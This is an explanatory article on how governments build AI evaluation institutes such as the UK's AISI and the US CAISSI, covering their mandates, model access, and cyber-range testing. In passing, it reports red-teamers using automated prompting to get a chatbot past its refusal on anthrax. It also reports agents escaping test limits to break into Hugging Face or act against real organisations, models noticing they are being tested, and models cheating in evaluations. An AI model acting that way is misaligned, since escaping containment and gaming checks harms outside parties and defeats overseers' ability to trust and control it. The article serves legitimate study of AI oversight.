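# How governments build research teams to evaluate advanced AI

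## What government AI evaluation institutes are and where they came from

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body whose staff test advanced AI models and tell ministers, other agencies and, to varying degrees, the public what those models can do and how they go wrong. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Roughly ten other governments have since set up similar bodies or agreed to join a network of them.

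The institutes depend on research scientists, who choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, and on research engineers, who build the software that runs the experiments. AI companies want the same people and pay them far more, so hiring is the first problem for a government that wants to test AI models.

The two institutes with the fullest public records are in Britain and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

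### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing therefore has to continue as new models come out, and a capability that one company controls may be available for anyone to download within months.

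An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. In one of AISI's tests, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and the evaluators record how far it gets. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. According to a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

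Evaluators need a different set-up to find out what a user can make a model do. The same report describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Staff who do this work form a red team, which attacks a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. AISI's red team passes what it finds to the company.

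An ordinary question-and-answer test can reveal a model's tendencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark (a standardized exam for AI models) that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown that models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

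Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix or withhold it. In May 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators measure what a model can do, since a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model could answer.

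### Why a government would want its own testers

AI companies already test their models and know them better than any outsider does. According to The Indian Express, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading companies train their models. The case for a public tester therefore can't rest on knowing the models better than the companies do.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, justified it by pointing to companies' conflict of interest, saying "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." A company that discovers a dangerous capability just before a launch bears the cost of any delay, while much of the harm from going ahead would fall on other people. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, makes a comparison with car safety. The US road-safety regulator runs cars with crash-test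 dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes safety standards. AISI and CAISI do similar testing but can't impose standards, because AISI has no regulatory power and CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so the most either can do with a bad result is report it.

Governments also have classified information that companies lack, and testers partly depend on it to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work or whether its cyber-attack would get past real defences. For this reason, AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and its taskforce on national-security testing included more than ten agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST. A private testing firm would struggle to provide this access and expertise.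 This seems a better argument for a government tester than companies' conflict of interest in testing their own models, which any competent outside tester could resolve.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, offers another reason, which is that governments need tests no model has seen. He argues that models learn from widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, scoring well on familiar questions without having the skill the questions should measure. Scale's business includes building tests, so he has an interest here. His argument also supports secret tests rather than government ones specifically, since a university could keep its questions secret too. The government and the company shared the work on DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the company brought the capacity to build the test.

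Having a research team already in place also helps a government respond quickly. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, told the newspaper that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that must respond to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. AISI had access to the model and published its findings six days after the announcement. A ministry that first had to find people who understood the question could not have done that. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so everyone else has to take that work on trust.

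### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute goes back to 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The same year, his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to bring AI researchers into government. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. It absorbed the taskforce, and Hogarth was still its chair in 2026.

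The American institute dates from the same month. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it was created under President Biden's executive order on AI to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of interested parties. AISI fairly describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, though it was first by only a matter of days and grew out of a taskforce that already had staff.

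At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such bodies in an international network. Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists eleven parties: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members first met in San Francisco later that year. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested a model before its release.

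The network includes only some of the countries that have institutes, and some of its members have none. The Indian Express names Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries that have formed institutes similar to the British one, but China and India are not on the Seoul list. Germany and Italy are on the list, though signing did not oblige countries to hire a testing team. The European Union gave the work to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and also enforces AI law, so it is a different kind of employer from a research institute.

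Australia started later and borrowed openly from earlier institutes. Leung visited its government leaders in 2025, and the country opened its own institute in 2026. On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed an agreement in Canberra under which their institutes will share findings, develop common evaluation practices and allow for staff exchanges (DSIT, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026). The exchanges may matter most to a new institute, because few people anywhere have done this work before. The same announcement gives the current name of the network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

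### What the changes of name signalled

The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

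After the name change, AISI had a narrower remit on social harms but kept its more speculative research, so it did not become a purely anti-crime body. In his letter, Kyle cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and says the country cannot afford to ignore such risks.

The United States first renamed its AI Safety Institute on 3 June 2025, when commerce secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to evaluate American and foreign systems, look for back doors in adversaries' models and guard American technology against burdensome rules abroad.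 Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as more or less unchanged, as did Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* nearly a year later. The tests support the second reading, because they still centred on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the official account of whom the centre serves now puts industry and national competition first.

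The second American renaming was part of a wider change in terminology and had little to do with the centre itself. On 29 September 2026, the date of The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the text, describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology. A system needs no new ability to be called "super intelligence", because the order keeps the government's existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com points out in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an article on NASA renaming its programmes.

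NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives no date for the change of name from CAISI to CAISSI. A Reuters report of 12 October 2026, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already uses the new name, so the change most likely came in the fortnight after the order. The centre's six official tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025. The only visible edits are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the mention of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

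### How civil-service employment works

AISI and CAISI are part of government departments, so the people they employ directly are subject, as public officials, to the same rules as other officials. Those rules are much older than AI, and each solves a problem that governments had.

A civil-service grade is a rank with a fixed pay range that applies across a department. In Britain the grades run from administrative and executive officers up through Grade 7 and Grade 6 to the Senior Civil Service. The main American scale, the General Schedule, has 15 grades of ten pay steps each, though some agencies, including NIST, use broader bands. A grade reflects the responsibilities of the post, not what another employer would pay the person who holds it. This protects public money, keeps pay similar for similar posts and stops managers from rewarding their friends. But it can also put a researcher with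 a rare skill in the same pay range as a capable policy manager whom no AI company is trying to hire. Even with the additions AISI can make to pay, its staff below the senior leaders earned at most £145,000 a year in 2026, according to The Indian Express, and many had given up packages worth millions of dollars.

Appointment on merit means that a post must go to the candidate who best meets its requirements. In the nineteenth century, ministers and party leaders in Britain and the United States handed out government jobs as favours. The Northcote–Trevelyan report criticised the practice in Britain in 1854, and the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker had murdered President Garfield. British law now requires selection on merit through fair and open competition. In practice, a department advertises the post, states the criteria, and has a panel score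 the applicants against them. An AI company can offer a brilliant researcher a job the day after meeting her at a conference, but a civil-service manager normally has to invite her to apply and accept that the panel may choose someone else.

Security clearance is the government's decision, after checks, that it can trust a person with sensitive information. Officials check the applicant's identity, criminal record and finances, and for higher levels they may interview the applicant about foreign connections and private life. Evaluation institutes need cleared staff because those staff may handle working instructions for weapons, unreleased models worth billions to a competitor, and intelligence about hostile states. The checks can take months, and they take longest for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have.

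## Setting the mandate and securing access to models

Before hiring anyone, the founder of an evaluation institute has to settle what the institute may do and how it will get access to models it doesn't own. These decisions determine much of the staffing. An institute that can fine companies needs people who can defend a finding in court, while one that depends on goodwill needs people the companies' researchers respect.

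### Research body or regulator

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) as a research body, which tests models and reports what it finds, rather than a regulator, which can also order a company to act and penalise it for refusing. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a minister said AISI's purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways to reduce those risks.

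A minister can set up a research body quickly, as a directorate inside a department, without new legislation. Almost all of its staff can be research scientists and engineers. Companies also have less reason to hide a flaw from people who can't punish them. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that AISI's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When the team finds such a fault, the company tries to fix it and reports back, which it might do less readily if each report could lead to a fine.

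The weakness of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is that it can't stop a release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records the government's position that the vast majority of AI systems need regulation only at the point of use, while AISI builds the evidence on risk. In a Commons exchange of May 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that existing law made a number of those images illegal. That is true, but the law applies once someone has made the image, and AISI had no power to hold the model back beforehand.

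A regulator could have that power, but it would also need investigators and lawyers. Its scientists would have to document every test well enough to hold up on appeal, which would leave them less time for new experiments.

### Which risks to cover

A focus on national-security risks suits a small institute. The government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that it can contribute, and politicians who disagree about what counts as bias can agree that a chatbot should not explain how to make anthrax. An institute with this focus mostly employs security researchers, biologists and chemists who can get security clearances.

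The argument for a wider remit is that far more people will encounter AI in a job application or a personal conversation with a chatbot than in a biological attack. Studying the harms from these everyday uses requires social scientists and statisticians, as well as data on how people use a system after release, which pre-deployment tests cannot supply.

The institutes' work is broader than their titles suggest. When the British government renamed AISI, Peter Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI has since published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. CAISSI has an Applied Systems team that studies which systems users prefer in real work and how much AI raises productivity. A founder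 who writes a narrow mandate should probably still hire a few people who know how to run experiments on human subjects.

### Who receives the findings

A team that advises ministers confidentially can get access to models more easily, because companies are more willing to share an unreleased model if the model's weaknesses won't appear in the press. Some results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, are also too dangerous to publish. Staff who write for ministers need security clearance and must be able to explain a technical result in two pages.

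Publication lets other people check the work and use it. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this case in a letter released in June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), after reports that the White House had told the American centre to stop publishing its findings. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure products. An institute that publishes needs scientists who can get a paper past reviewers and someone to decide which details to leave out.

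AISI does both, and Parliament also makes demands on it. The Commons business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, asked in July 2026 for a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date in the recess. A founder who expects the institute to answer to a legislature as well as to ministers needs staff for that work too.

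### AISI and its agreements with developers

AISI obtains models through voluntary agreements with their developers. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, before and after release, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it had also seen Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. They describe its operating model as under threat because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

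Ministers have promised a stronger legal footing but have not provided one. In July 2025, when an MP asked about compulsory pre-deployment testing, the government said it would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By May 2026 the Liberal Democrat spokesperson was asking the Commons where the bill was. That October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His plans included amending a cyber-security bill to cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not to AI companies.

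AISI has not publicly asked for compulsory access to models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards. AISI would be expected to say this because its next test depends on the same developers, so the statement isn't strong evidence that its staff think voluntary access is enough.

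### CAISSI and Executive Order 14409

CAISSI is also a research body, but the commerce secretary has given it the extra role of industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated in September 2026, it is a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST and acts "as a startup within government". President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, ranging from measurement science, voluntary standards and security research to national-security evaluations, coordination between agencies and analysis of international competition.

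This mandate requires a different mix of staff from AISI's. Alongside its cyber, chemical and biological, agent-security and frontier-assessment teams, CAISI has a Partnerships team that manages its agreements with companies and universities and helps to write standards. Its evaluators also prepare briefings and memos for officials. It is awkward for CAISI to be both the companies' contact point in government and the examiner of their products, because it has to keep them willing to call while telling other agencies what is wrong with their models.

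The agreements began in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware noted that the agreements now covered every major American frontier developer, but that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to establish it in law, but none had passed. A future commerce secretary could therefore reorganise or close the centre without asking Congress.

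A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model meets the threshold, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

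The most important change for testers is that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-security agency CISA now lead the work, and the director of the NSA determines whether a model is covered. They must consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not name CAISI. The order leaves the centre's agreements in place, but on cyber capabilities the centre now works alongside a classified process that it does not run. The order creates no comparable process for biological or chemical risks.

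Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

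The order does not make testing compulsory, and one clause states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in this approach: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order relies on existing budgets. It tells the federal personnel office to expand one hiring route, for cyber-security specialists, but provides no new posts for AI research scientists. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said in August that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way.

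The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Competitors that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse a request for early access, even though it is voluntary under the order.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, gives the AI Office the powers that the British and American institutes lack. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since August 2026.

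The Office can demand documents from a provider. If the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model. It may request access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

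Before the Commission fines a provider, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the provider can then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. An evaluator at the AI Office may therefore produce evidence that a large company's lawyers will contest, and has to work with lawyers and case handlers from the start. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, so the Office doesn't have to employ every specialist itself, but it still needs staff who can tell whether the experts have done the job properly.

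The Act governs only models that companies place on the EU market, and it creates no general right to examine a model before release. A company that offers a model only to American organisations would probably have no obligations to the Office for that model. The enforcement powers are also too new for anyone to know whether companies that face fines become less open with testers.

### What testers receive and what they lack

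An agreement to "give access" can mean many things, and the details determine what an evaluator can conclude.

CAISSI's agreements cover assessment before and after release. Assessment after release matters because a developer can change a model or its safeguards after the early test. AISI, like CAISSI, gets versions without safeguards. In a test AISI published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, ran with their safeguards disabled and took over a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This result applies to versions of the models that ordinary users don't have.

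Reasoning traces are the working text that a model generates before its final answer. They are most useful when evaluators want to know why a model did something. For example, AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and a trace that includes a comment that the task looks like a test is about the most direct evidence available. Companies often show customers only a summary of this text or hide it entirely. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not mention reasoning traces, so a founder would be wise to request them explicitly.

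Since AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their models, they can't look up whether a model that does well on biology questions was trained on similar ones. They also can't check whether a company trained the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to keep documentation on their training methods, data and computing power, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Congressional Research Service thinks American companies that join the framework under Executive Order 14409 may face more questions about architecture and training data, but nothing obliges them to answer.

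Time before release is often the scarcest of these. In AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with five days could complete only two such runs one after another. Running them in parallel helps if the institute has enough computers and the company allows the traffic, but not if a puzzling first result means the team has to design a second experiment. Short access therefore favours institutes that build their tests in advance and keep engineers ready to run them.

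All this concerns models that a company plans to release. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to the summary by Inc. Russia. Outsiders often can't check whether a company keeps to its own safety limits during that period. A government relying on pre-deployment testing would then learn about a capability only after the company had been using it for some time. AISI planned to respond with draft standards on monitoring and transparency, which would again be voluntary.

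### How access can narrow

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for a group of approved organisations. It did not give the model to AISI, for reasons largely outside the institute's control. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

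Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and a senior official said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

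On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him describing weeks of talks with the US government and the companies to "retain access". The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that access to OpenAI's models continued, though they don't show how early AISI got it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the earlier episode as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. That goes further than the reports of a request for prior review, and ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.

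Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In practice, an institute risks hiring specialists to evaluate models and then not getting access to them.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Defenders of voluntary access can point to real results. Access began within months of AISI's creation, without waiting for legislation, which the government has still not produced. NIST's agreements leave room to respond quickly as models change, whereas a statute has to define in advance which models it covers and what "access" means. The most useful things companies provide, such as versions without safeguards and engineers who promptly explain odd results, are hard to require by law.

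When access is voluntary, the company decides what to share and when. A company with something to hide has the strongest reason to decline, so the models that most need testing may go untested. A careful company also accepts a delay that a less careful competitor avoids. The institute may hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company whose next model it hopes to see. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. In the United States, a bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require pre-deployment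 evaluation for certain models.

Opponents of compulsion reply that it could end the informal cooperation. A company under a legal duty may send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and hand over only what the law requires. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it, because the one authority with strong powers has had them only since August. Opponents also assume that companies cooperate purely out of goodwill. Companies benefit too, because the testers find faults for them and bring in expertise from the security services, and a statute would not take those benefits away.

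A law is harder to defend in Britain, which is home to no major AI developer and could only regulate companies through what they do or sell there. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. A British statute also could not overrule a request from the White House. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access to frontier AI with other governments. They are concerned with the country's use of the technology in general, but a guarantee that covered testing would address the September problem more directly than a domestic law.

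The United States is in a different position because the leading developers are under its jurisdiction, so a duty to provide access would bind them. Congress could have another agency enforce that duty while CAISI's scientists continue to test and advise. This would protect some of the scientists' informal relationship with companies, though companies would know that a bad result might reach the enforcer.

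Compulsory testing would also change staffing needs. An institute with voluntary access can choose which models to examine closely and decline the rest when its staff are busy. If the law requires a test before every frontier release, the institute's workload depends on when companies launch their models, and a shortage of evaluators either delays a release or reduces the test to a formality. A government that wants compulsory testing therefore has to hire enough evaluators for the busiest month and keep them employed when there are fewer releases.

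## Working out which skills an evaluation needs

Once a founder knows which models the institute will see, they need to decide whom to hire to test the models. Following one evaluation from start to finish shows who does what.

AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back from the public, is a good example because AISI has published so much about it. The main task was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, then take complete control. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

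### Choosing the threat and designing the task

Someone first has to decide which danger to test for. AISI keeps a list of risk areas and revises it with advice from across governments, society and national security, but each team still has a lot to choose from. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's cyber team, explained that the team had mostly stopped running experiments on spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) because it thought the risk was real but already well evidenced, and its own skills suited other parts of the problem better. The people an institute has already hired therefore partly determine which threats it studies, and a founder should consider this before filling the first few posts.

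A domain expert then turns the threat into a task. AISI's cyber team began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a server and finds a hidden string of text. Software can grade these instantly by checking the string. AISI still uses them. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

But capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem pointed out that nearly all of them use Linux servers, that every machine can usually connect to every other, and that there are few false trails and no monitoring to evade. Players also post solutions to public challenges online. An attack on a company involves long stretches of dull searching, and something the intruder finds in one part of the network may only become useful in another. "The Last Ones" tests this kind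 of sustained work, so its designer has to know how intruders move through real networks, not just how language models work.

### Building the network

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attacks. Ghanem described how AISI set out to build such ranges. The team runs a hypervisor, software that lets one physical computer act as many, on its own powerful servers, so engineers can mix Windows and Linux machines, put firewalls between parts of the network and safely install software with known flaws. They chose this over extending the simpler system they used for capture-the-flag challenges, which would have handled Windows and realistic monitoring poorly.

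The range also needs a coherent story. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network works. Tools that generate ranges automatically tend to lose such connections.

Few people can build all this. Ghanem said this is because those who can are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. Most of the ranges on sale were for training human staff or for testing much older kinds of AI, so AISI brought in the American security company SpecterOps. A SpecterOps advertising brochure (2026) quotes AISI thanking the company for "designing and building" the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

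A range also has to keep the attacker inside it. In 2026, according to its own account of the incident, AISI compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI's *Blog* records the security changes that followed. It also describes an earlier warning in April 2026, when an open-source agent that the institute's engineers had put inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. An institute that tests cyber-attacks therefore needs security engineers from the start, with enough authority to stop a run.

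### Finding out what a person could do

A score of 22 steps out of 32 means little without what evaluators call a human baseline, a measure of how hard the steps are for a person. Public capture-the-flag challenges come with one, because hundreds of people have already tried them and the organisers recorded their times. For a private range, the institute has to pay skilled people to attempt it or else estimate the baseline. The 20 hours AISI gives for "The Last Ones" is an estimate, so it shows roughly how much work the model did but can't support a precise claim about how much faster the model is than a person.

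Whoever sets the baseline must also decide which people to compare the model with and what tools to give them. In the study behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, novices and more technical users had eight hours and the help of August 2025 chatbots, and both groups found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult. RAND's researchers report that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of these challenges with AI agents, so a human study can go out of date within about a year.

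### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A research scientist usually decides what help the model should get, and a research engineer builds it.

In the Mythos test, the main help the model received was a large budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI let it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, so AISI expected that a larger budget would have produced a better result. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) add in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI's set-up told models whether they had completed the whole task but gave them no hints about partial progress.

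Some elicitation can't be automated. In one exercise that Ghanem described, an expert reads the agent's reasoning between actions and suggests what to try next. In another, the expert plays an unsophisticated criminal and asks the model to explain an attack step by step, pressing for more detail wherever an answer looks worrying. These sessions produce impressions rather than scores, but they can reveal an ability that nobody has built a test for. The institute therefore needs its experts available while it has access to the model, as well as when it designs the tasks.

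### Running, grading and reading transcripts

Engineers run the attempts, and software records how many of the 32 steps the model completes. If AISI had recorded only complete takeovers, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

Even a good scoring system doesn't show why a model failed. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the model never completed it. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. An official who saw only the score might have mistaken the failure for evidence that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

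To find this out, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. An institute with thousands of runs can't read everything, so research engineers build tools that pick out the passages worth a closer look. AISI has released two, Inspect Scout and Transect. A cyber specialist still has to judge whether a strange command was a mistake, a clever attack or cheating. If a model cheats by finding an answer that the designers left exposed by accident, for instance, the scoring software may give it full marks for an attack it never carried out. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

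### Writing for officials and for the developer

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce a problem and fix it. An official needs to know how serious the problem is and what to do about it, and may have ten minutes to find out. AISI's public post on Mythos Preview serves officials well. It concludes that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It adds that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The post ends with advice on software updates, access controls and logging.

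The writer also has to record exactly which version of a model the institute tested, because the April and May scores for Mythos Preview belong to different versions with the same name. In May 2026 the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI warned at the time against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error.

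### What had to be ready before April

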